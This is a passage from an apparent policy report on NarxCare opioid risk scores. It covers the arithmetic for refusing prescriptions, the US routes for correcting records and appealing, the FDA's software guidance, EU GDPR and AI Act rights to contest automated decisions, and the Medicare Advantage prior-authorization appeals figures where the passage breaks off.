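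Suppose, using invented numbers, that an overdose counts as a harm of 1,000, a refusal counts as a harm of 10, and refusing removes a fifth of the overdose risk. Refusal is then justified only if p × 0.2 × 1,000 > 10, which means the patient's risk, p, must be above 5%. The earlier estimate for a patient with an ORS of 600 or more was 1.2%. Refusing her would prevent an expected harm of 2.4 and cause a harm of 10.

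A prescriber may use the same rule with different numbers. He doesn't feel the patient's pain, so he might count only a tenth of C. He may also assume that if he doesn't prescribe, the patient can't overdose, which makes q equal to 1.

| Prescriber's view | C | q | Refuses above a risk of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts the full harm and a realistic benefit | 10 | 0.2 | 5% |
| Assumes refusal removes all the risk | 10 | 1 | 1% |
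| Feels only a tenth of the harm | 1 | 0.2 | 0.5% |
| Does both | 1 | 1 | 0.1% |

A prescriber who ignores most of the harm and thinks refusal removes all the danger refuses anyone whose risk is above 0.1%, so he turns away the patient at 1.2%. Either mistake alone would be enough to make him refuse her, so correcting only one won't protect her.

The result depends on the values, and someone could reasonably object that a death is far more than 100 times as bad as a refusal. With q at 0.2 and a risk of 1.2%, refusal becomes justified once L is more than about 417 times C. The ratio might be that high for a patient with a sprained ankle who can manage on ibuprofen. A ratio that high is much less plausible for a patient who would lose a treatment she has relied on for years, go into withdrawal and have no other doctor. The same score can therefore justify different decisions for these two patients.

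The most doubtful number is q. The economist Angela Kilby told The New York Times that such algorithms are meant to identify people at higher risk, not to determine whether a new prescription would change that risk. A patient who is already addicted may be in great danger with or without the prescription. If the cohort results are treated as causal, they give very different values of q. Zhou and colleagues' finding would make q about 0.48, which lowers the threshold from 5% to about 2.1%, still above this patient's risk. In Larochelle and colleagues' study, overdoses were 16% more common with tapering, which would make q about −0.16, though that difference could be due to chance.

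If q is negative, refusing adds to the risk, so no score can justify it, and a higher score strengthens the case for prescribing. With q at −0.16, refusing a patient with a 1.2% risk adds an expected loss of about 2 to the original harm of 10. Refusing one with a 5% risk adds 8. A doctor who cuts off the highest-scoring patients first would then start with the patients whom refusal harms most.

Instead of refusing an opioid prescription, a doctor can prescribe a smaller supply, offer naloxone, treat an addiction or ask colleagues to review the case, as the Veterans Health Administration does for its highest-risk patients. If those steps halve the patient's risk from 1.2% to 0.6%, refusing can prevent only half as much harm but still causes the same amount.

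The ORS helps estimate only p, and not very accurately. To estimate C and q, a doctor needs to know things that often only the patient can tell her, such as how bad the pain is, what happened the last time the patient stopped, whether she has another doctor, and where she would turn without one.

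## How a patient can challenge a score in the United States

Bamboo Health offers patients no way to appeal a Narx Score or an ORS. A patient can ask for corrections to her prescription record, ask the clinician to reconsider, complain to a licensing board or sue. These routes can remove a false entry and may sometimes reverse a refusal, but a patient whose record is accurate has no one to ask to change her score.

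### Getting a copy of the record

Suppose a patient in a state with Oregon's rules has just lost her opioid prescription and suspects that a score was the reason. She can start by asking her provider which PDMP information caused concern, as Bamboo Health's *NarxCare® and Patients* suggests. This is a good question because the answer should consist of prescriptions she can check. It also gives the provider a reason to open the prescription list if he has seen only the score.

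Next, she needs a copy of her PDMP record. In Oregon the copy is free, according to the Oregon Health Authority's *Patient Rights*. She submits a form and a copy of her photo ID, and staff respond within ten business days. She also has a right to know who has looked at her record. If the clinic opened the record on the morning it dropped her, the timing supports her suspicion but can't show whether anyone considered the score.

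Other states make this harder. In Minnesota, a patient can also get a free copy, but she must have her form notarised, and the state releases only the last 12 months of prescriptions, according to the Minnesota Prescription Monitoring Program's *Patients Rights regarding Privacy and Disclosure*. A Narx Score can count prescriptions from the last two years, so she may want to check whether her clinic's report goes back further than her copy. She can separately request an audit of searches under her name, according to the program's *Forms- Request PMP History*.

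The South Carolina Department of Public Health keeps six years of data and lets patients choose which dates the report covers. It requires a notarised form and mails the report only to the address on the patient's ID, which is awkward for anyone who has just moved.

### Finding an error and getting it corrected

The patient can compare the copy with her pill bottles, receipts and appointments. A wrong quantity or date is probably a pharmacy's typing error. A run of unfamiliar prescriptions may instead appear because PDMP software, which links records that seem to belong to the same person, has linked the wrong ones. Clinicians use software called PMP AWARxE to search state databases. Its help page *What is a Patient Report?* explains that each linked record has an ID, which the report shows beside every prescription from that record. Her prescriber could check in a minute whether the unfamiliar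 prescriptions all share an ID. If they do, the software may have merged her record with a stranger's.

In Oregon, she must request a correction in writing and identify the disputed entry by details that include the date of the report, so she can't skip the first step. The Alaska Prescription Drug Monitoring Program requires the same details. Oregon's staff ask the pharmacy to investigate on her behalf, but they don't edit the entry themselves. According to the Oregon Prescription Drug Monitoring Program's *Patient Prescription Correction Request* (2015), all the data come from pharmacies, so the pharmacy must correct its own system and submit a new record.

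If the state refuses her request or hasn't granted it within ten business days, she can appeal. The Oregon Health Authority then holds a hearing, where it must establish that its information is correct. This is valuable because a patient who never collected a prescription would find it very hard to prove it.

New Jersey puts more of the work on the patient. Under *N.J. Admin. Code § 13:45A-35.12*, she has to write to the pharmacy, follow its procedure, explain the basis for the correction, specify the exact change, and provide documents showing both the error and the correct information. Under the D.C. Municipal Regulations' *Requests to program to correct prescription monitoring data*, patients also go to the pharmacy or other dispenser, but a prescriber can make the request too. In Wisconsin, patients send the state a *Report of Suspected Errors in WI ePDMP Data* (2024). According to an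 earlier version of that form (Wisconsin Department of Safety and Professional Services, 2023), only the pharmacy or dispenser that submitted the data could correct it.

In all these places, the correction depends on the business that made the entry, which may also have just refused to serve the patient. Only Oregon's published procedure clearly gives her a hearing if she and the pharmacy disagree.

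Even in Oregon, Kathryn could find it difficult to correct the record of her dogs' prescriptions. The correction form has boxes for the wrong medication, quantity or date, a missing prescription, and "other". A pharmacy that supplied the dogs' drugs may have entered the drug, quantity and date correctly, and used Kathryn's name because she was the customer. She would then have to tick "other" and argue that the entry is incorrect because it leaves out the dog. An official could reasonably reply that the pharmacy did dispense those tablets under her name.

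Even a simple correction can take four weeks in Oregon, not counting mailing time or an appeal, if staff use the full ten business days to supply the copy and another ten to answer the correction request. Pharmacies report new prescriptions much faster. In Maryland, they must do so within 24 hours, according to the Maryland Prescription Drug Monitoring Program's *Patient Data Request* (2025).

Four weeks is a long wait for someone whose doctor has stopped her opioids abruptly, given the deaths among veterans in the first 25 days after stopping. She shouldn't wait for the correction before going back to her prescriber. He can't change the record, but he can call the veterinarian or the pharmacy that afternoon and prescribe based on what they tell him.

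### Going back to the prescriber or pharmacist

Once the pharmacy corrects the data, the software should produce a new score the next time someone runs a report, but any copy of the old score in a hospital's notes may stay there.

Even if a prescriber believes the patient, he can't correct her NarxCare score, according to Bamboo Health's page for patients. He can still write the prescription, but the pharmacist will see the same score and may not know why the prescriber disregarded it, so he would do well to call the pharmacy first.

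The company's advice to refused patients has become slightly less helpful. In an older leaflet, Appriss Health told them that the scores were not intended to be "a basis for any clinical decision". On its current page, the company says only that they are not intended to be the "sole basis" for one. A patient could once have quoted the leaflet to a doctor who gave her score any weight at all, but the current wording supports her objection only if he relied on nothing else.

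Patients often try another pharmacy when a pharmacist refuses to fill their prescription. Lindell's *Walgreens Joins CVS in Fighting DOJ Opioid Lawsuits* cites a Pain News Network survey of 2,961 pain patients and caregivers in late 2023. More than 90% of those with an opioid prescription reported delays or problems that year. Most went to another pharmacy, and nearly 20% still couldn't get their drugs. The respondents chose to take part, so they probably had more trouble than most patients, and shortages caused many of the failures. Few patients would know that each new pharmacy that supplies them an opioid adds to their pharmacy count, which can raise both their Narx Score and their ORS.

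### When every entry is correct

Elizabeth Amirault complained that illness, surgery and "different doctors" had counted against her. If her record is accurate, a request to correct it will fail, as it should. At a hearing under Oregon's rules, the state would only have to show that the pharmacies had supplied the drugs on the listed dates.

Bamboo Health's page separately tells patients who believe their scores are wrong that a formula calculates every patient's score the same way, and refers anyone who thinks the *data* are wrong to the state. But a consistent formula can still produce a wrong score. If it treats every extra doctor as a warning sign, it will do so even for a woman whose surgeon, pain specialist and family doctor all prescribed for the same hip. The state can't help her, because it corrects prescription records and not the company's weights.

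The same problem affects the man whose ORS of 320 came from his age and gender. Only Bamboo Health can change how the formula scores him, unless a regulator steps in, as a petition to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has requested.

### What HIPAA adds

The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) is the main federal law on the privacy of medical records. Its privacy rule also lets patients see their records and ask for amendments. The rule applies to health insurers, data clearinghouses and most healthcare providers, including pharmacies. A provider generally has 30 days to supply a copy and 60 days to act on an amendment request, and can extend either deadline once by 30 days.

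The right of access covers records that a provider uses to make decisions about the patient. If a hospital saves a Narx Score in her chart and staff consult it before refusing her opioids, she has a good argument that she is entitled to see it, but she isn't entitled to the formula. If a pharmacist only viewed the score on a screen and saved nothing, there may be no copy to request. The clinician's notes could be more useful than the score because they may record why he refused. A note that gives a high score as the only reason would be strong evidence for a later complaint.

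The right of amendment is weaker. A provider can refuse a request if the information is accurate and complete, or if somebody else created it and is still available to amend it. A hospital could use either ground to refuse to change a Narx Score, since the software did produce that number and the hospital didn't calculate it. A pharmacy that typed the wrong quantity into its own system can't use the second ground. HIPAA therefore gives a patient some leverage over the pharmacy even in a state with a poor correction procedure. If the pharmacy accepts the amendment, it must also make reasonable efforts to notify others who might rely on the old version in a way that harms her.

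If a provider refuses to amend a record, the patient can submit a statement of disagreement. The provider must link the statement to the disputed record and include it in future disclosures of that record. Amirault could use one to explain her surgery and her different doctors. This is the only route here that guarantees a place for the patient's own account, but the statement stays with the hospital's chart, so a pharmacist who opens NarxCare won't see it.

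HIPAA is less useful against the state or the vendor. A PDMP doesn't treat or insure anyone, so HIPAA applies to it only if the agency that runs it is covered for some other reason. The Oregon Health Authority tells patients that HIPAA protects their PDMP information, but protection from disclosure is different from a right to amend, and the agency's *Patient Rights Handout* cites a state statute and a state rule for the right to a correction. A vendor that handles records for a hospital has HIPAA duties as its contractor, but the patient makes her request to the hospital. If the agency, vendor or hospital ignores her, she can't sue under HIPAA, but she can complain to the federal Department of Health and Human Services.

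### Complaints to licensing boards

Bamboo Health suggests contacting state offices about a refusal, but the medical board is the only one of them with authority over the doctor. The board can investigate and discipline the doctor, but it generally can't order him to write a prescription. Investigations often take months, so a complaint is unlikely to help with the patient's current pain.

A complaint about the doctor's conduct is more likely to succeed than one about the refusal to prescribe, because doctors may lawfully decide that opioids are unsuitable. Dropping a long-term patient without notice is harder to defend, as is refusing to look at her prescription list after she says it contains a mistake. She can cite the company's warning against using a score as the sole justification for a decision, though a board doesn't have to treat a software manual as a professional standard.

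A complaint to a pharmacy board raises the same issues, except that a pharmacist shares legal responsibility for the prescriptions she fills. She can say that she had doubts and that the law expected her to act on them. The patient's best answer is that the pharmacist did not try to resolve those doubts, for instance by calling the prescriber.

Boards could do more by setting rules than by handling individual refusals. A board could tell its licensees that a score alone is never an adequate reason to refuse, which would give frightened doctors a statement to keep on file. But boards also discipline doctors for prescribing too much, so a doctor may not believe the reassurance.

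### Disability claims against the pharmacy chains

Some patients have sued pharmacy chains for discriminating against disabled people. The two main cases concern alleged limits on the dose and length of opioid prescriptions. Neither involves a Narx Score, but a rule refusing opioids to everyone above a certain score would raise much the same legal questions.

Edith Fuog has had chronic pain since breast cancer and a serious infection. In *Fuog v. CVS Pharmacy, Inc*, Judge William Smith (2022) recounts her allegations that six CVS pharmacies in Florida had refused her opioid prescriptions and that she had tried about two dozen others. She offered the pharmacists her medical records and pleaded with them to call her doctor on his mobile phone. She also complained at least twice to the company's headquarters but got no answer. By her account, CVS had turned cautious federal advice to doctors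 into a fixed limit, and its pharmacists refused any prescription that exceeded both 90 MME a day and seven days.

CVS asked the judge to throw the case out. At that stage a judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual claims are true and decides whether they would amount to a breach of the law. He had dismissed an earlier version in September 2021, but in May 2022 he let the revised claim against CVS Pharmacy go ahead on three grounds:

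- Large opioid prescriptions might be so closely tied to disability that refusing them amounts to refusing disabled people, much as a ban on wheelchairs would.
- A fixed limit might deny disabled patients the individual judgement of a doctor and a pharmacist.
- CVS might have failed to make a reasonable accommodation, meaning an adjustment that gives a disabled person proper access to a service.

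The third ground matters most for contestability. The judge found it plausible that a process of prior approval, extra scrutiny or appeal would be a reasonable accommodation, and said it could protect both Fuog's rights and CVS's interest in examining large prescriptions. He was deciding only whether the case could continue, and did not find that CVS had the policy or had broken the law.

The other case failed. Susan Smith, who is also disabled and takes opioids for pain, sued Walgreens and Costco in August 2020. Clearinghouse's case summary, *Smith v. Walgreens Boots Alliance, Inc*, records that Costco denied having a restrictive policy, while Walgreens said it applied its policy to all patients in the same way. After several rewritten complaints, a federal judge in California dismissed the case for good in September 2022. Smith appealed the Walgreens decision and lost in January 2024.

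In *Smith v. Walgreens Boots Alliance, Inc.* (2024), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit held that none of the studies Smith cited connected disability with prescriptions above the alleged limits. The court also rejected her request for an accommodation, reasoning that anyone with a large enough prescription might face the same difficulty, so disabled and non-disabled customers had a "like experience".

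Fuog had stronger facts, including many more refusals, a clearly defined limit, and studies linking disability to larger opioid prescriptions. But the courts also disagreed about whom to compare disabled people with. The Ninth Circuit used other customers whose prescriptions exceeded the limit. The judge in Fuog's case used everyone with an opioid prescription, and asked whether disabled patients got the same professional attention.

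The Ninth Circuit's comparison seems too narrow. A shop that bans dogs for every customer must still make an exception for a service dog. Walgreens could answer that a customer without a disability doesn't need a dog to shop, whereas someone recovering from major surgery might need a large opioid prescription as badly as Smith did. That is a fair distinction, so evidence about who actually exceeds the limit is essential. The appeal decision isn't binding precedent, so another court could choose the broader comparison.

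A patient suing over a score would need similar evidence. Cochran and colleagues found that disabled people were among the most likely to have a high Narx Score but low-risk answers. That would help her case, but it doesn't establish what share of high scorers are disabled. She would also have to identify a rule, such as a hospital's policy of refusing everyone who scores above 600. A nurse practitioner who looks at a score and decides for himself is instead exercising the kind of professional judgement that Fuog said she wanted.

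Class actions face other obstacles. Both opioid rulings discuss an earlier case in which HIV patients accused CVS of making their medication harder to get. Law360's *Doe One et al v. CVS Health Corporation et al* (2018) reports that in June 2025 a judge refused to let the patients sue as a group because their claims didn't have enough in common. *HIV, AIDS Patients End Disability Bias Suit With CVS* (Elletson, 2026) reports that the two sides agreed to end the case in April 2026. Patients refused opioids because of their scores could be even harder to group, since each would have a different record, illness and pharmacist.

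Meanwhile the government has been penalising the opposite mistake. In October 2026 CVS agreed to pay $315 million to settle a Justice Department case over medically unnecessary opioid prescriptions (ABC News, *CVS agrees to pay $315 million to settle case over opioid prescriptions*, 2026). A pharmacy chain that compares this settlement with the outcome of Smith's case has little financial reason to refuse fewer patients.

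### What each route can change

| Route | Data | Score | Decision | Rule | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State or pharmacy correction | Yes, if the entry is false | Only through the data | No | No | In Oregon, a response in 10 business days; longer with a hearing |
| Asking the prescriber or pharmacist | No, except a pharmacy's own entries | No | Yes | Only if that person sets it | Possibly the same day |
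| HIPAA amendment | Yes, in a provider's own records | Only if the correction reaches the PDMP | No | No | Up to 60 days, plus one 30-day extension |
| Board complaint | No | No | Indirectly, through discipline | Possibly, through guidance | Often months |
| Disability lawsuit | No | No | Possibly | Possibly | Three years and five months in Smith's case, which she lost |

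## What the law says about scores and the right to contest them

A patient whose record is accurate but whose score is misleading needs a law that applies to the company responsible for the formula. In the United States, the most obvious candidate is medical device law, because the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can demand evidence that a device is safe and effective. European law instead gives people rights against some automated decisions.

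### Four conditions for staying outside the device rules

The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempted some software that helps clinicians make decisions. To qualify, the software must meet all four conditions set out in FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026).

| Condition | Do the opioid scores meet it? |
|---|---|
| The software doesn't analyse medical images, or signals from tests and sensors | Yes. It uses prescription records, age and gender |
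| It displays or analyses medical information about a patient | Probably |
| It supports or provides recommendations to a health professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition | Disputed |
| It lets the professional review the basis of a recommendation independently, so that she doesn't have to rely mainly on the software | Disputed |

Axios' *FDA weighs when software becomes a medical device* reports that Bamboo Health considers NarxCare "expressly exempt from FDA regulation" because it makes no clinical recommendations and only helps providers reach their own decisions. Nabarun Dasgupta, an epidemiologist who has evaluated prescription monitoring programs, called this "splitting hairs".

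The argument is also awkward because the third condition covers software that does support or provide recommendations. If NarxCare did neither, it would need a different exemption, such as the one for software that only stores, transfers or displays data. Its list of prescriptions might qualify, but a score fits less easily because the software has to calculate it.

The fourth condition matters most to a patient who wants her doctor to consider more than her score. The FDA recommends that companies describe in plain language what goes into the software, how it works, what data they used to develop it and how well it did in testing, even if the software is proprietary. Bamboo Health does some of this by listing the inputs to the ORS with their weights and disclosing where the training data came from.

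But the FDA also recommends that the software warn users about missing data, and a doctor can't tell from a Narx Score of 000 whether data are missing. The published precision of 75% would mislead a doctor about how well the ORS performs. If a hospital shows only a three-digit number in the patient header, its staff have nothing to review until they open the full report.

In one of its examples, the FDA treats software that suggests next steps after a mammogram as a device. The hypothetical developer trained the software on 100,000 cases but doesn't adequately disclose what information it uses, whether the training and testing data were independent, or which variables drove a particular result. Bamboo Health discloses more than that, so the example isn't decisive, but it is far from certain that NarxCare meets the fourth condition.

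### Two petitions about NarxCare

In May 2023 the Center for U.S. Policy, a nonprofit that works on substance use, asked the FDA to treat NarxCare as a misbranded device. FDA's *CDRH Petitions*, a list of requests to the agency's device centre, records that the petitioners also wanted a warning letter and a mandatory recall. One of them, the pain specialist Lynn Webster, argued that doctors need to know enough about a score to override it. Webster could find no public information about what went into NarxCare's scores, according to Anson, in *Petition Asks FDA to Take NarxCare Off the Market*. (Bamboo Health published its overview that September.)

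The FDA rejected the petition on 21 July 2023 as "not within the scope" of its petition process. Inside Health Policy reported that the agency said it can't take enforcement action because of a citizen petition, but promised to investigate the matter. The FDA therefore didn't decide whether NarxCare is a device, and Bamboo Health can't cite the rejection as approval.

The Doctor Patient Forum, Bev Schechtman's group, filed a second petition in March 2025, asking the FDA to classify and regulate NarxCare as a medical device. This petition may be harder to dismiss on the same ground because it doesn't ask the agency to punish anyone. The FDA's list still showed no response in April 2026.

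The FDA has a political reason to hesitate. Ben Zegarelli, a lawyer who specialises in device regulation, told Axios that calling NarxCare a device could bring the agency into conflict with some state laws. The FDA might prefer to leave the software to the states, since it runs on their databases.

### What the FDA changed in January 2026

The petitioners had a stronger case in 2023 than they would have now. Under the FDA's 2022 guidance, software that gave a risk score for a specific disease or condition failed the third condition and therefore counted as a device. An industry coalition petitioned the FDA to withdraw the guidance. According to National Law Review, the agency refused in January 2025, then loosened some of the guidance's positions a year later.

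The FDA issued the new guidance on 6 January 2026 and reissued it with a minor correction on 29 January. The guidance no longer includes the statement about risk scores. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, point out that the FDA stops short of accepting that risk scores meet the third condition. Instead, it lists several of them as products for which it will use "enforcement discretion", meaning it won't enforce the device rules even though the software may be a device.

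The agency took the same approach to software that recommends a single option. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) stresses that the FDA hasn't changed its interpretation of the statute on this point. A future commissioner could therefore regulate this software more strictly without a new law.

None of the guidance's examples concerns opioid misuse or addiction. The closest is a score for the risk of future cardiovascular events, calculated from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. The FDA would leave that score alone, but not if it used genetic data with no established relevance or predicted an event within the next 24 hours.

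An opioid score has some of the same features, since a doctor can understand why dose or an overlapping sedative might matter, but the evidence for it is weaker. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* lists software without verification and validation among the types the FDA still regards as devices, and independent validation of the ORS is scarce. The ORS also has no stated time period, so a regulator couldn't easily compare it with the 24-hour example. The company would argue that the score isn't a prediction. The FDA could plausibly decide either way on whether the score is a device, but it currently favours leaving such software alone.

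The FDA also changed its guidance on automation bias. In 2022 it discussed the bias under the third condition and warned that people are more likely to accept a single output than to choose critically from a list. In the 2026 version, it moved the discussion to the fourth condition and dropped that warning, though it still treats urgency as making the bias worse. The warning was the part of the FDA's reasoning that applied most directly to NarxCare, because a three-digit score is a single output.

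Cooley criticises the FDA for supporting its concern with only one article, from a 2004 aerospace conference. The criticism of the footnote is fair, but recent experiments with doctors give the concern much better support.

Some researchers still rely on the old wording. Wang and colleagues wrote in February 2026 that the FDA "explicitly" treats risk scores as failing the third condition, and they cited the 2026 guidance for it. The change doesn't affect their other argument, that clinicians may be unable to review the basis of a NarxCare score, because that argument concerns the fourth condition. It also doesn't affect Jennifer Oliva's claim in *Dosing Discrimination* that the FDA has the authority to regulate these scores. Her 2022 article relied on guidance that the agency has since replaced, but the authority comes from the statute.

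The statute also includes another route, which neither petition used, at least as the FDA's list summarises them. Software that meets all four conditions can still lose its exemption if the health secretary finds, after notice and public comment, that it is reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences. Someone would have to supply evidence of those consequences, but the present system collects very little of it.

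Hall Render's *FDA Requests Input on Non-Device Software Functions and Patient Safety* (2026) explains that companies don't have to report harm from software that isn't a device. In its 2024 report on such software, the FDA found more benefits than risks but acknowledged that harmful events might be underrepresented for this reason. The agency asked for comments for its next report in July 2026. The request was open for a month, and a patient who went into withdrawal after a pharmacist misread her score could have commented if she had heard about it in that time.

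A complete victory at the FDA might require Bamboo Health to prove that the score works and to report injuries, but a patient with a misleading score would still have nobody to hear her objection.

### When a score counts as a decision in Europe

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. The right does not apply to decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with explicit consent. If the exception is a contract or consent, people can still demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

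The word "solely" seems to rule out a complaint about opioid scores, because a doctor or pharmacist always makes the final decision. The EU's Court of Justice considered much the same problem in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA (C-634/21). A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor SCHUFA score. When the applicant asked how the score was calculated, SCHUFA gave only a general description, citing trade secrecy. SCHUFA also argued that the lender had made the decision, not the agency.

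The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the judges reasoned, people would be left without an explanation, because the lender had never seen the formula and the agency that knew it wouldn't have to explain it. American patients face a very similar problem when a doctor can't explain a Narx Score and Bamboo Health replies that the doctor made the decision.

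Suppose that a clinic in Germany used the ORS and refused someone like Elizabeth Amirault. A court would have to answer three questions.

- **Did software evaluate her automatically?** It did, and the ORS resembles a credit score in comparing her with people who had a bad outcome. A Narx Score ranks her past exposure to drugs, so the vendor could argue that it is only a summary. But the GDPR's definition of profiling covers any automated evaluation of personal aspects, including health and behaviour.
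- **Did the result affect her significantly?** Losing treatment for severe pain almost certainly qualifies. The SCHUFA ruling concerned contracts, and a refused prescription may not involve one, but Article 22 itself isn't limited to contracts.
- **Did the clinician draw strongly on the score?** This is where most cases would be won or lost. The German court that referred the SCHUFA case had found that a poor score led to refusal in almost every case. Amirault's account of the nurse practitioner would point the same way. Bobby Mukkamala, the surgeon who checked his patient's history after seeing a high score, did not draw strongly on it.

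The court didn't define "strongly", and refusal rates alone wouldn't prove that a clinic relied strongly on a score. A clinic might refuse 90% of its high scorers because their prescription lists worried the doctors, who would have done the same without a score. Better evidence would come from comparing them with similar patients whose doctors could see the list but not the score. If those doctors refused far fewer patients, the score accounted for many of the clinic's refusals. The vendor's instruction not to use a score as the sole justification wouldn't be much of a defence, because the legal test depends on how clinicians actually use the score.

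A patient who won on all three questions would be in a strong position, because prescriptions are health data. Article 22 allows automated decisions based on health data only with explicit consent, or under a law that serves a substantial public interest, and in either case with suitable safeguards. Consent would be doubtful if a patient had to give it to get pain relief. A government would therefore probably need to pass a law, with safeguards, for a system like NarxCare.

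### What an explanation has to contain

In a second credit case, an Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated check by Dun & Bradstreet had found her credit inadequate. In February 2025 the Court of Justice ruled (C-203/22) that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Giving her a complicated formula wouldn't be enough, because she couldn't understand it. The court suggested that a company might explain how much different personal data would have changed the result.

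For Kathryn, this would have meant learning which prescriptions raised her score and what the score would have been without some of them. She could have recognized the drugs prescribed for her dogs without seeing any code.

The judges also rejected a blanket exception for trade secrets. A company that wants to keep something confidential must show it to a court or data protection authority, which then weighs the company's interest against the individual's.

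Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, gives people a right to ask an organisation that used certain high-risk AI systems what role the system played in a decision and what the main elements of the decision were. The article was set to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules on which systems count as high-risk, to December 2027 at the latest for the systems that Article 86 covers. The proposal did not change the date of Article 86 itself, but the right is of little use until those rules apply.

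It might not help with opioid scores even then. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes emergency triage and public authorities' decisions on eligibility for healthcare, and an ordinary clinic's prescribing fits neither well. An opioid score could also count as high-risk because it is a medical device, but Article 86 doesn't cover systems that qualify only that way. The Narx Score may fall outside the Act altogether, because the Act isn't meant to cover software that only follows rules written by people, and a weighted average with fixed weights looks much like that. The older GDPR is more promising for a patient.

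### American duties to test and to hear appeals

No general federal law gives Americans the rights in Article 22, but regulators and states have imposed some narrower duties. In 2024 the federal health department issued a rule on "patient care decision support tools" under Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, which bans discrimination in healthcare that receives federal money. From May 2025, hospitals, clinics and pharmacies covered by the rule had to make reasonable efforts to identify which of their tools use race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability as an input, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from each of those tools.

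The newer ORS counts age and gender, so it falls within that duty. A hospital might check whether its doctors refuse middle-aged men more often than their medical needs justify. The Narx Score uses none of the listed traits, so a hospital wouldn't have to look for it, though the general ban on discrimination would still apply. If disabled patients get high Narx Scores because they need more doctors, a hospital that looked only for suspect inputs would miss the problem. The rule also gives a refused patient no way to appeal her score.

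Colorado tried to create a right to contest such scores. As passed in 2024, its AI Act covered systems that were a "substantial factor" in important decisions, including those about healthcare. This included systems that assist in a decision and can alter its outcome, which is much easier to show than that a doctor drew strongly on a score. After an unfavourable decision, a person would get the main reasons, a chance to correct wrong data and an appeal, with human review where technically feasible.

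Hospitals might have qualified for an exemption in the 2024 text. It applied to healthcare providers covered by federal privacy law when an AI system's recommendation needed a clinician to act on it and wasn't considered high-risk. Bamboo Health's insistence that it makes no recommendations could make the exemption harder for a hospital to claim, since the score would have to be a recommendation.

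Legislators postponed the Act's start from February to June 2026, and its terms are still disputed. The 2024 text is therefore a better guide to what an American appeal right could look like than to what a patient in Colorado can demand today.

### The case for a right to contest

The legal scholars Margot Kaminski and Jennifer Urban made the fullest argument for such a right in *The Right to Contest AI* (2021). American proposals at the time mostly relied on audits and impact assessments to check systems in advance. Kaminski and Urban accept that these are useful, but also want individuals to be able to challenge decisions. They draw on due process, the American tradition that the government must give people notice and a fair hearing before taking something important from them. The Constitution generally doesn't require this of private clinics or pharmacies, so legislators would have to.

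Since *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), courts deciding how much process the government owes someone have weighed what she stands to lose, how likely a mistake is and how much extra procedure would reduce that risk, and what the procedure would cost. The first two factors favor more process for patients refused opioids. A long-term patient may lose her treatment and her doctor, and the score behind the refusal is poor evidence about her. An audit might reveal that NarxCare works badly for people with several specialists, but it wouldn't reveal that Kathryn's record included prescriptions for two dogs.

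Kaminski and Urban classify rights to contest by whether the law sets precise procedures or only a general standard, and by whether it gives people substantive rights as well as procedural ones. Oregon's correction process is precise, with ten-day deadlines and a clear test of whether the entry is correct. The GDPR's right to contest is much vaguer. A company normally has a month to tell the person what it has done about her request, but the regulation doesn't set out how a review should work or what a challenger must prove.

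The second distinction is crucial for scores. If a law gave Amirault a hearing but no standard for winning, Bamboo Health could show that it had applied its formula correctly, and she would lose. She needs a rule that overturns the refusal if the evidence about *her* doesn't support it, even when the score was calculated correctly.

The most practical objection is that reviews would take up busy clinicians' time. But in the one state for which Bamboo Health gives figures, only about 1% of patients have a Narx Score of 600 or more. A practice with 10,000 similar patients would have about 100 who score that high. If it refused all of them, half objected and each review took 20 minutes, the reviews would take about 17 hours in total. A pain clinic would have many more high scorers, and some reviews would take much longer than a call to a vet. Still, a review is needed only when a patient is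 refused and objects, so a clinic overwhelmed by reviews is probably refusing many people.

Trade secrecy is a weaker objection here than in most cases. Bamboo Health already publishes the inputs and weights of its scores, and most challenges wouldn't need the details it withholds. A patient who says her five doctors share one clinic needs to know that the number of doctors counted against her, but she doesn't need the exact conversion table. When the withheld details do matter, a judge or regulator can examine them privately, as the Dun & Bradstreet ruling requires.

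The objection about gaming is stronger. Someone who sells pills could learn to use one doctor and one pharmacy, and could falsely claim that some prescriptions were for a dog. The databases are partly meant to encourage the first behavior, because a person with one prescriber can't collect the same drug from five, though a patient could also lower her score by buying on the street. A reviewer can check the claim about the dog by calling the vet. A right to contest doesn't oblige anyone to believe an explanation, and checking it will catch some lies that a score never could. The 56-year-old man on testosterone got his ORS of 320 from two inputs, age and gender. Neither can be gamed, because he can't change his age and has no reason to lie about his gender.

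## What appeals have achieved against other automated decisions

Opioid scores have no appeals process of their own, so nobody can count how often a review would reverse a refusal based on one. But people have challenged other automated decisions, including private Medicare insurers' refusals to pay for care, benefit debts that the Australian government calculated from tax data, and shortfalls in the computerised accounts of British post offices. Many won, but their victories rarely helped anyone else until a lawsuit or scandal forced a broader correction.

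### Medicare Advantage refusals

Medicare Advantage plans are private insurance plans for people on Medicare, the US public programme mainly for those aged 65 and over. For many services, the insurer must agree to pay before the patient gets the care. Insurers refused 4.1 million of these requests in whole or in part in 2024, according to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), which analysed data that insurers report to the government. A patient can appeal, usually with her doctor's help, on the grounds that she needs the care. The insurer reviews its own decision first.

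Insurers refuse care after a hospital stay much more often than care in general. *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (HHS OIG, 2026), a report by the federal health department's inspector general, examined requests for admission to skilled nursing facilities, which provide nursing and rehabilitation. The report covered 19 companies with about 86% of Medicare Advantage members, according to PALTmed (2026), a medical association for nursing-home care. The table combines the report's figures with KFF's.

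| | All services, 2024 | Nursing-facility admissions, June 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Requests refused | 7.7% | 12% |
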